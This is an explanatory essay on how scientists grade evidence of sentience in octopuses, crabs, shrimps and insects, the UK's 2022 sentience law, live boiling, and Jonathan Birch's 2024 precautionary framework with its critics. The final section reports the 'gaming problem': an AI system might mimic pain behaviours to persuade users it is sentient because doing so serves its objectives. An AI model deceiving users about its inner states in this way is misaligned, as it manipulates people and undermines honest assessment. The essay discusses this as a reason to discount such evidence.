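Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) commissioned a review of cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods, two groups whose legal status people were already debating. The resulting *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies.

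Birch and his colleagues began with seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991 and the EU's advisers had used in 2005. The working party had vertebrates in mind, so it looked for opioid receptors, although other substances might regulate pain in a crab. It also counted any response "functionally similar" to a human's, which would include a reflex.

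Birch and colleagues replaced these with eight criteria. The first four are neurobiological and the rest behavioural:

1. The animal has nociceptors, the receptors that detect harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that can integrate information from different senses.
3. Neural pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines, change its response to harmful stimuli in the way one would expect if they were reducing pain or distress.
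5. It makes motivational trade-offs, and does so flexibly enough to suggest that its brain weighs threat and reward on a common scale.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending or guarding the injured part of its body.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways of avoiding them. Merely becoming more or less sensitive to a stimulus doesn't count.
8. When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for instance by learning to administer it or by choosing it over food.

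For each criterion, the reviewers state how confident they are that a group of animals meets it. "Very high" confidence means that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means that they are convinced although some doubt remains. "Medium" means that they have concerns about the reliability of the evidence, while "low" and "very low" mean that there is little or nothing to go on. Low confidence does not mean that the animals probably fail. Only high and very high confidence count towards the grade:

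| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | What the reviewers advise |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protection is clearly merited |
| 5–6 | Strong | Welfare law should treat the animals as sentient |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Protection may be reasonable, for instance if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | Some | Nobody should rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | Unknown if research is lacking, unlikely if good research shows the other traits are absent |

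The reviewers call this a rule of thumb. They regard criterion 8 as compelling on its own and criterion 1 as a small part of any case, but each adds one to the count. They decided against numerical weights because any choice of weights would be partly arbitrary. But counting the criteria equally is also a choice of weights, and it conflicts with the reviewers' own view of how much each criterion matters.

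### True crabs, criterion by criterion

*Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) sets out the case for decapods in more detail. The best-studied decapods are the true crabs, which include shore crabs and edible crabs but not hermit crabs.

The evidence that true crabs have nociceptors is mostly indirect, since nobody has conclusively recorded activity from one in any decapod. But blue crabs express genes for ion channels that detect harmful stimuli in many other animals. One of these channels is related to a fruit-fly channel called "painless", and flies without it don't avoid harmful heat. Insects, which are close relatives of crustaceans, also have nociceptors. Crump and colleagues therefore have high confidence that true crabs meet criterion 1.

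Their confidence in criterion 2 is very high. Crab brains contain structures called hemiellipsoid bodies, which integrate information, and true crabs have proportionately the largest of the 19 decapod species researchers compared. In one experiment, crabs that repeatedly saw the same threatening visual stimulus stopped trying to escape. When the experimenters changed the background, the crabs reacted again and activity in their hemiellipsoid bodies returned. But nobody has traced a pathway from nociceptors to these regions, so confidence in criterion 3 is low.

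For criterion 4, Crump and colleagues cite other drug studies besides the disputed opiate ones. An antidepressant that acts on serotonin removed the striped shore crab's usual preference for dark places. In another species, a chemical related to noradrenaline impaired learning from unpleasant events and improved learning from rewards. The clearest result comes from crayfish, which are not true crabs. Stressed crayfish avoided the lit arms of a maze, and an anti-anxiety drug made them willing to explore those arms again. Crump and colleagues have very high confidence on this criterion, which seems generous for true crabs.

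They also have very high confidence in criterion 6, based on five studies, though they find none of them fully convincing on its own. When experimenters pulled a claw off edible crabs, the crabs touched the wound more than crabs that had shed a claw themselves. Shore crabs injected with formalin in one claw rubbed that claw with the other.

The best evidence of learning comes from an experiment with a dark chamber and a light one. Some crabs received shocks in the light chamber, and each had a partner that received the same shocks in the dark one. A day later, the crabs shocked in the light chamber took longer to enter it than their partners did, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference. This gives high confidence in criterion 7. Confidence in criterion 5 is low. Confidence in criterion 8 is very low because nobody has tested whether an injured decapod will seek out a painkiller.

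True crabs therefore meet five criteria (1, 2, 4, 6 and 7), the minimum for "strong" evidence. If a reader rated the drug studies as medium, the evidence would only be "substantial".

Applying the same scheme to the other groups gives these results:

| Group | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
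| Squid and cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters and caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

Crump and colleagues call the evidence for caridean shrimps "substantial" in their conclusion, but their own ratings support only two criteria. Scientists have done almost no research on sentience in penaeid shrimps, which people farm commercially. The reviewers found no high-confidence evidence that any group fails any criterion, so much of the difference between an octopus and a nautilus in the table may come from how much scientists have studied each.

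### Did the higher bar change the answer?

BAR required one credible indicator, while the 2021 scheme requires animals to meet five criteria for a recommendation that the law treat them as sentient. The scheme also sets a higher standard for individual experiments. In 2017 Birch thought the hermit crabs' choice between keeping a shell and avoiding a shock was enough to cover all decapods. Crump and colleagues, including Birch, have only medium confidence that hermit crabs make such trade-offs, so that evidence no longer counts towards a grade.

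They give several reasons. Crabs left the preferred shells at an average of 17.7 volts and the others at 15.0 volts. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.0465), which considers only effects in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given p = 0.093. The experiment that used a single level of shock did find a significant difference, but the two kinds of shell have different shapes and may transmit a shock differently. In the later experiment with odours, a concentrated smell of mussels kept crabs in their shells just as the smell of a predator did.

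This supports the commentators who had warned against relying on one indicator. Although the test was stricter, Birch and colleagues made a broader recommendation than Birch had in 2017, when he said that nautiluses needed separate studies. They advised the government to treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, which met one criterion each.

The reviewers argue that the law should be consistent. British law protects all mammals, even though much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. A law that covered true crabs but not lobsters would confuse people and favour whichever animals scientists happened to have studied. These are good practical reasons, but they mean that the grades alone don't determine which animals are protected. Evidence about a well-studied group can still extend protection to its relatives, much as evidence about one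 species did under BAR.

### What the 2022 Act requires

The government accepted part of this advice straight away. On 19 November 2021 it confirmed it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to decapods and cephalopods, as LSE announced in *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The bill became law on 28 April 2022.

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all cephalopods, all decapods and all vertebrates except humans. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. The Act requires the Secretary of State to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government is having "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. The Secretary of State must respond to Parliament within three months. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural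 traditions and regional heritage.

The law lets a committee ask whether ministers have paid all due regard to the animals' welfare, and requires ministers to answer. This is weaker than the duty Crump and colleagues describe, which would require policymakers to pay that regard. The Conversation's *Lobsters and octopuses have feelings says new animal welfare bill* criticised the bill because the government would not have to carry out any of the committee's recommendations.

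The Act also doesn't regulate what a cook, a fisherman or a scientist does to a crab. Birch and colleagues had recommended several measures that would have done so:

- adding cephalopods and decapods to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against causing animals unnecessary suffering
- adding decapods to the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which already covers cephalopods
- banning declawing, in which fishermen remove a crab's claws and return it to the sea
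- banning the sale of live decapods to untrained handlers
- banning live boiling and several other methods of slaughter where a more humane one is available, unless effective electrical stunning comes first

In 2026 Crustacean Compassion was still asking ministers, in *Join the #PodSquad*, to add the animals to the 2006 Act. PETA UK's *Tell the Government to Close the Loophole* asks the government to add decapods to the 1986 Act.

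LSE's *The science of feeling* (2022) credits Birch's findings with persuading the government to extend the bill. The timing supports this, and the UK government's *Related documents* for the Act include the review. But campaigners were also pressing for the change. Eurogroup for Animals' *UK Sentience Bill passes final stages to recognise decapod and cephalopod sentience* mentions a petition with almost 60,000 signatures and an open letter signed by the British Veterinary Association, among others. European legislators had also rejected similar scientific advice on decapods before 2010, so a favourable report was not enough by itself. The review probably gave ministers a respectable basis for a change that campaigners already wanted and that cost industry very little. The Act left out the recommendations that would have cost industry more.

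### Boiling crustaceans alive

The main development since then concerns regulations from 2015, which already required people in England to kill animals without avoidable pain, distress or suffering, even animals that had no more specific protection. Birch and colleagues pointed this out in 2021, but added that it was very uncertain which methods of killing invertebrates would comply.

A foundation put the case against live boiling to Defra and threatened legal action, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). On 22 December 2025 the government published Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England*, in which Defra promised to publish guidance on which methods of killing decapods comply with existing rules, and to make clear that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method".

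The government had promised guidance explaining what the 2015 regulations already forbid, but newspapers reported a coming ban, as in The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms*. The shellfish industry's trade body, SAGB (2026), was still waiting for that guidance in January. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes a letter, reported in July, that relied on England's commitment to publish guidance and urged the Welsh government to adopt the same reading of the law.

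### Could a machine pass the test?

The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins objected to the criteria themselves. In *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing which animals are sentient* (2022), she argues that simple machines could easily meet all eight, and that humans do many complex things without being conscious of them. In her view, the framework leaves much doubt about whether crabs are sentient, and legislators need to know about that doubt.

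Crump and colleagues had already conceded some of this in the article she was answering. They accept that any set of behavioural and neural traits could conceivably occur without sentience, but they argue that it is wrong to demand certainty when animals may be at risk of severe suffering.

That is a good answer to someone who wants proof, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty from Adamo's MoNETA example, which is that a trait is weaker evidence of sentience if things that feel nothing can have it. Unconscious humans, for example, feel nothing but still meet four of the criteria: they have nociceptors, integrative brain regions, pathways between them and responses to painkillers. This doesn't show that the test misclassifies humans, since an unconscious person normally still has the capacity to feel.

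The machine example is harder to assess. A robot has no literal nociceptors or brain regions, so it could meet those criteria only if we accepted artificial equivalents. We could reject these and apply the test only to animals, whose nervous systems share some evolutionary history with ours. But the reviewers deliberately looked for functions instead of particular vertebrate structures, and the more weight they give to function alone, the harder it is to explain why the robot shouldn't count.

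### Insects, and birds in 1969

Birch and colleagues designed the criteria for use on other animals too. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, including Crump and Birch, applied them to six orders of insects, using more than 250 papers. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria with high or very high confidence, as did adult cockroaches and termites. True crabs had met five. Under the scheme's wording, welfare law should treat these insects as sentient, but the 2022 Act doesn't cover them. In 2017 Birch had rejected a lower evidential bar partly because of the burden of regulating fruit-fly research, but fruit flies meet the higher bar too.

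This could suggest that five criteria are too few. Defenders of the threshold reply with a comparison from American law. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds. By their count, birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with high or very high confidence on the research available in 1969, most of which was on pigeons. If legislators were right to protect birds on that evidence, it is hard to argue that six criteria are too few for a fly.

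A sceptic might say that birds were more likely to be sentient anyway, whatever the published studies showed. The defenders answer that this was much less obvious at the time, when behaviourism was influential in psychology and many people thought consciousness required a neocortex, which birds lack. But the law left out birds used in research and farming, where protection would have cost the most. The precedent therefore supports modest protection on modest evidence more than it supports rules that would impose heavy costs on laboratories or insect farms.

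The same defenders suggest three ways to reduce false positives without missing many more sentient animals:

- **Negative evidence.** The count should distinguish a trait that nobody has looked for from one that good studies have failed to find. At present both add nothing.
- **Weights.** Valuing a painkiller might be worth two points and simple learning one, with weak studies earning only part of the score. People could then vary the numbers to see whether their disagreements affect the result.
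- **Evolutionary history.** Researchers should consider how readily a trait evolves or disappears. Genes for detecting harm are ancient and widespread, so fleas probably have them even if nobody has checked. Complex social life has evolved and disappeared repeatedly within one subfamily of bees, so a trait like that in a few species reveals little about a whole order.

The third suggestion would improve on both BAR and the 2021 scheme, which generalise across a group without accounting for how variable each trait is. None of the changes is likely to remove insects from consideration altogether. Only one study in the insect review found evidence against a criterion, and it concerned whether bees and their relatives value painkillers. The defenders conclude that better scoring might change which precautions are justified for insects, and even whether welfare law should cover them, but that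 some precautions would probably still be justified.

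## What is a sentience candidate, and is it a better test?

The eight criteria help grade the evidence that an animal is sentient, but someone still has to decide how strong that evidence must be and what should follow from it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) offers a procedure for both decisions. He intends it for any being whose sentience people reasonably dispute, including insects, fetuses, patients who don't respond after a brain injury, lab-grown brain tissue and AI. He doesn't expect science to settle soon whether these beings are sentient, so he asks whether each is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, which he thinks experts can answer on present evidence.

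### Candidates and priorities

A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
- It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

The first condition requires positive evidence of sentience, because scientists can't conclusively rule out sentience in anything, but the evidence doesn't have to show that the being is probably sentient. Birch accepts that "irresponsible to ignore" is partly a value judgement, and he doesn't set a number of criteria that an animal must meet. Experts have to judge case by case, so candidacy is a less precise standard than BAR was.

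The second condition is practical. An expert might think a little-studied animal could well be sentient but have no idea what harms it. Any welfare rule for that animal would be a guess, so Birch would rather have scientists study it first.

An investigation priority is not yet a sentience candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one, and people already treat it in ways that might call for precautions if it were. The research clause in version 1.1 of ACT was a forerunner of this category, but it included a presumption of protection if the research was inconclusive. The definition of an investigation priority has no such presumption.

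### Which theories count as realistic?

To decide which possibilities are realistic, Birch sets out five positions on what sentience requires, from the narrowest to the broadest:

- **R1:** brain mechanisms that only primates have, for instance in part of the prefrontal cortex.
- **R2:** the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that only mammals have.
- **R3:** the neocortex in mammals, or a structure that does similar work in another animal, such as the pallium in birds.
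- **R4:** mechanisms centred on the midbrain, which all vertebrates share, but only in vertebrates.
- **R5:** those midbrain mechanisms, or a structure that does similar work, such as the central complex in insects.

Birch doesn't choose between them. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he would give no single theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being correct. He proposes that scientists who disagree about the right answer can still agree that it probably lies in this range, and he calls that agreement a "meta-consensus".

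Some views fall outside the range. One is that sentience requires language, but people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced without it. Another is that sentience depends on the sheer number of neurons, but people born without a cerebellum can have otherwise normal cognition, even though the cerebellum typically has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only about 16 billion.

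Crabs feel nothing if R1, R2 or R4 is correct. R3 and R5 leave the question open, because a crab's brain might perform the relevant functions with different structures. Evidence about how crabs learn and integrate information therefore matters even to a scientist who favours R2, if they consider R3 or R5 a realistic possibility.

### Three principles and a citizens' panel

Birch then states three principles for acting on this evidence:

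1. We should not cause sentient beings gratuitous suffering, whether deliberately or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if no reasonable ethical view could defend the activity that causes it, or if the people responsible fail to take proportionate precautions.
2. If a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk making it suffer without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Policymakers should reach a decision and not leave the matter open indefinitely.
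3. They should reach it through an informed, inclusive and democratic process, and revisit it periodically and when important new evidence appears.

A proportionate precaution does enough about a risk without going too far. Birch thinks experts can estimate how much a measure would reduce a risk, but have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. In his example, the scientific advisers who recommended closing British schools in March 2020 implicitly judged that protecting vulnerable people from COVID-19 outweighed the harm to children. Birch objects that a small group made this trade-off for the whole country using its own values, though he doesn't say the group was wrong.

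He would give such questions to a panel of at least 150 citizens, chosen at random to resemble the population. They would hear from experts, deliberate in groups of 10 to 25 and vote. They could also bring in extra members to speak for those affected, including animals. Elected representatives could accept, change or reject the panel's recommendations.

The panel puts each proposed precaution through four tests, which Birch calls the PARC tests:

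- **Permissibility in principle.** Could the measure ever be acceptable, given human rights law and the public's shared values?
- **Adequacy.** Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would?
- **Reasonable necessity.** Does it avoid harms and costs beyond those needed for adequacy?
- **Consistency.** Does it fit with how society treats comparable risks, and does it avoid creating a serious new one?

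### Stunning a crab before boiling it

Birch thinks a ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning them would be proportionate, but he offers this as a proposal for a panel to debate. The panel might compare a voluntary code for restaurants, a law requiring them to stun crabs before boiling them, and a ban on selling crab.

All three would probably pass the first test. A law requiring stunning restricts cooks, but it violates no absolute human right, and Birch expects the panel to exclude very few options at this stage.

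To help the panel judge adequacy, experts would say how confident they are that stunning makes a crab insensible, and how long an unstunned crab might suffer in the pot. The citizens would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. They would probably find a voluntary code inadequate if few restaurants followed it, and the stunning law inadequate if the equipment often paralysed crabs without making them insensible.

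If stunning is adequate, the ban on selling crab fails the test of reasonable necessity, because it imposes avoidable losses on fishermen, restaurants and diners. The panel should also look for ways to make stunning cheaper, such as letting small restaurants buy crabs that a supplier has already killed humanely.

The last test requires the panel to compare crabs with other animals. Few people would defend boiling a bird alive, so the panel would need an evidence-based reason for allowing it with crabs. The panel would also struggle to justify a rule that left out lobsters, which Birch considers candidates too. And it should ask whether the rule would lead restaurants to switch to another animal or method with a greater risk of suffering.

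The stunning law would probably pass all four tests, but it is an easy case because it costs little. If the panel were considering ending crab fishing, the result would depend much more on how heavily its members weighed a crab's possible suffering against people's jobs, and the tests give no formula for doing so.

### What changed between 2017 and 2024

When Birch relates the framework to other precautionary ideas in the book, he discusses Daniel Steel's work but not BAR or ACT. The differences are still clear from the two texts:

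| | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One credible indicator in one species | A realistic possibility of sentience, with enough evidence to design precautions |
| Unit of classification | The order | Any group the evidence supports, sometimes only adults |
| Consequence | Animal protection law should cover the animals | Policymakers must consider precautions |
| Who decides | Lawmakers, once the evidence meets the bar | Experts on candidacy, a citizens' panel on precautions, elected representatives on the law |
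| Justification | A precautionary principle, applied to animals | A shared duty to avoid gratuitous suffering |

The most important change is that meeting the standard of evidence no longer leads directly to legal protection. In 2017, an order that met it was supposed to come within the law, but in the 2024 framework candidacy starts a debate that may end in no action. Birch imagines scientists finding enough evidence to make microscopic dust mites candidates. A panel might still conclude that no measure to help them would be proportionate. This makes it easier to recognise an animal as a candidate, because recognition no longer commits anyone to a particular law.

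The justification also changed. Birch wrote the 2017 paper for readers who already accepted precaution. He now wants to persuade people who reject it in every other area, including climate change and public health. He starts from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every major religion and every reasonable secular ethics supports in some form. He then asks how this duty applies when we aren't sure whether a being can suffer. The answer can't depend on each person's private opinion, because then any cook who doubted that crabs feel anything would be allowed to boil them alive. Birch concludes that anyone who ignores a realistic possibility of suffering is negligent or reckless, even if they mean no harm.

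This broadens the argument's appeal, but the argument still needs a view about precaution. Someone might accept the duty but think it applies only to beings that are probably sentient. Birch replies that this view would permit negligence. But his reply assumes that disregarding a small chance of suffering is negligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Shrimps, insects and worms

Under the 2017 principle, evidence from a hermit crab was enough to cover penaeid shrimps, because both are decapods. Under the newer framework, the shrimps are only an investigation priority. Birch cites Nicholas Strausfeld and colleagues, who mapped the hemiellipsoid bodies, the integrative brain regions found in crabs, in 13 crustacean lineages. They found them throughout the decapods, but those of the whiteleg shrimp, the most commercially important farmed species, were miniaturised and poorly differentiated.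 Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, so a region that has shrunk this much may no longer do much for the animal.

The 2022 Act nevertheless covers penaeid shrimps, and Birch still defends their inclusion on practical grounds. He also suggests that companies should need a licence to farm candidates or investigation priorities that no existing welfare rules cover. To get one, they should have to sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, pay for research.

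Birch has moved adult insects up to sentience candidates. He cites an experiment in which Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between heated feeders. The bees would accept a hotter feeder if they expected sweeter sugar water there. He also cites tests of "judgement bias", in which researchers train an animal to expect a reward after one cue and a punishment after another, then see whether stress makes it less willing to take a chance on a cue in between. Researchers have repeatedly found such biases in bees and fruit flies, and many take the same result in mammals and birds as a sign of mood.

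Birch extends sentience-candidate status to all adult insects because they all have a central complex. He classes larvae as investigation priorities because their central complex is not fully developed. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, object that the more popular theories link consciousness to connections across the brain, so the presence of one region may not matter much. They also note that Birch calls this a judgement call on which different expert panels could disagree.

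In 2017, Birch used nematode worms and fruit flies as examples of setting the bar too low. Nematodes are also an investigation priority, which doesn't automatically bring laboratory research on them under regulation. But fruit flies are now candidates, so a government that followed the book would have to consider precautions for them.

### How neutral is the framework?

Birch (2025) summarised the book in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, which appeared in the same journal as his 2017 paper. By 1 December 2026 the journal had listed 21 commentaries on the summary but no reply from Birch, so the best available answers to his critics are in the book and his interviews.

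Several critics doubt that the framework is as neutral as Birch wants. Daniel West titled his 2026 commentary *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that Birch himself discusses reputable theorists who deny the "consensus" claims. They also ask why he dismisses the idea that plants or bacteria are sentient as speculative but treats midbrain theories as credible.

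Birch presents the meta-consensus as a proposal, so the existence of dissenters doesn't refute it. But he supports it by placing theorists along the scale from R1 to R5, which shows that each position has defenders, not that defenders of R1 accept R5 as a realistic possibility. The case for treating insects as candidates depends heavily on scientists accepting that possibility.

Lakhany (2026) argues in *Walking the Tightrope* that plants and bacteria pose a dilemma for Birch. Birch allows that a reasonable person may hold biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, but his criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms for lacking evidence that a biopsychist considers irrelevant. If he drops the requirement for such evidence, every living thing becomes a candidate and the framework gives no guidance. If he keeps it, he takes a side in a dispute on which he meant to stay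 neutral.

Birch anticipates part of this, saying that a biopsychist can accept the range from R1 to R5 as the best basis for policy now while hoping for evidence that will widen it. He gave 80,000 Hours a better answer, using the example of someone who says that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but is fine on Wednesdays. We can reject this claim without knowing whether bacteria feel anything, because nothing supports it over the alternatives.

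That reply rests on the second condition for candidacy. Nobody knows what would make a bacterium's life better or worse, so nobody can design a precaution for it. Birch could exclude bacteria on that ground alone and stay neutral about whether they are conscious. His first condition isn't neutral, though, because he uses R1 to R5 to decide which possibilities are realistic. Lakhany is right about that, but a completely neutral framework would be of little use to a government.

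### Which risks, and whose attitudes?

Birch still gives priority to avoiding false negatives, which he thinks usually do more harm than false positives. Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, asks him to justify this priority separately for different kinds of case, and to explain more fully why the framework produces different recommendations for them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show why this matters, since caution can lead people to different policies. A cautious person who most wants to avoid hurting fish will restrict fishing on modest evidence of pain, while one who most wants to avoid restricting people's liberty will wait for stronger evidence.

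Żuradzki also asks Birch to distinguish between forms of risk aversion, because they can support different policies. In an invented example, a charity can help either 1,000 chickens, which it is sure are sentient, or 100,000 shrimps, which it thinks have a 10% chance of being sentient. Each sentient animal would benefit equally. Choosing the shrimps would help 10,000 sentient animals on average, compared with 1,000 for the chickens. A director who wanted to avoid the worst outcome, 100,000 animals left to suffer, would choose the shrimps, but one who wanted to avoid spending the whole budget on animals that feel nothing would choose the chickens.

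Birch can answer that a citizens' panel should settle such choices using the public's attitudes to risk, but this works only after experts have decided that a being is a candidate. To decide that, they have to judge which possibilities it would be irresponsible to ignore. Birch's objection to letting experts impose their values applies to that judgement too.

In *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*, Carranza Pinedo (2026) examines how precautions should depend on our uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient. In Birch's framework, precautions vary with uncertainty only after an animal becomes a candidate. Experts must then tell the panel how strong the evidence is, and weak evidence can't justify drastic measures. Beings below the threshold are researched, but there is no debate about precautions for them, even ones that would cost almost nothing.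 Birch's licensing proposal softens this rule for farmed animals. A sliding scale would avoid the sudden change at the threshold, but policymakers would have to agree on rough probabilities of sentience, and Birch doubts that they can.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also think Birch's principles might lead to far more radical conclusions than he draws. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had one millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, insects together would have as much of that capacity as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the world's population. On some ethical views, insect welfare should then be our highest priority.

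Birch still rejects calculations that put the welfare of different species into a common unit. He leaves the comparison to citizens' panels, but his critics doubt that a panel would act boldly against established human interests. Relying on such panels makes the framework easier for a government to adopt, but if insects do suffer, it may not prevent most of their suffering.

### Why AI needs different evidence

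An AI system, unlike a crab, can learn which behaviours scientists count as evidence of pain. It may have learned from human descriptions of feelings, and its designer may want users to believe it has them. LSE (2023) quotes an essay in which Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews point out that persuading users of its sentience could serve many of a system's objectives even if it felt nothing. Birch calls this the gaming problem and would discount any marker that a system or its designer may have gamed. He would look instead for "deep computational markers", features of a system's internal workings that some theories link to consciousness. One is a global workspace, which makes selected information available throughout a system. If an AI system had learned to build one without anyone designing it to, Birch would treat the system as a sentience candidate. He also wants regulation to be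 ahead of the current technology, and licences for companies whose work carries even a small risk of producing a candidate.

Marino rejects the whole approach in *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient* (2026), arguing that sentience evolved from feelings and that no amount of computation can produce them. If she is right, computational markers are not evidence of sentience. But Birch needs only a realistic possibility that she is wrong, and several of the theories he relies on imply that she is. Wanja Wiese raises a different concern in the commentary *Artificial Sentience: From Computational Functionalism to Behaviourism?* (2026). Birch's markers depend on computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. If researchers could identify those computations only from a system's behaviour, the gaming problem would return. Mads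 Hansen and Christoffer Olesen make a more moderate objection in *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience* (2026). Scientists identified the markers of sentience in living things, where some of them help the organism keep itself alive. The same markers may be less reliable in a machine that doesn't maintain itself, so Birch might need stronger evidence for an AI system than for an insect.
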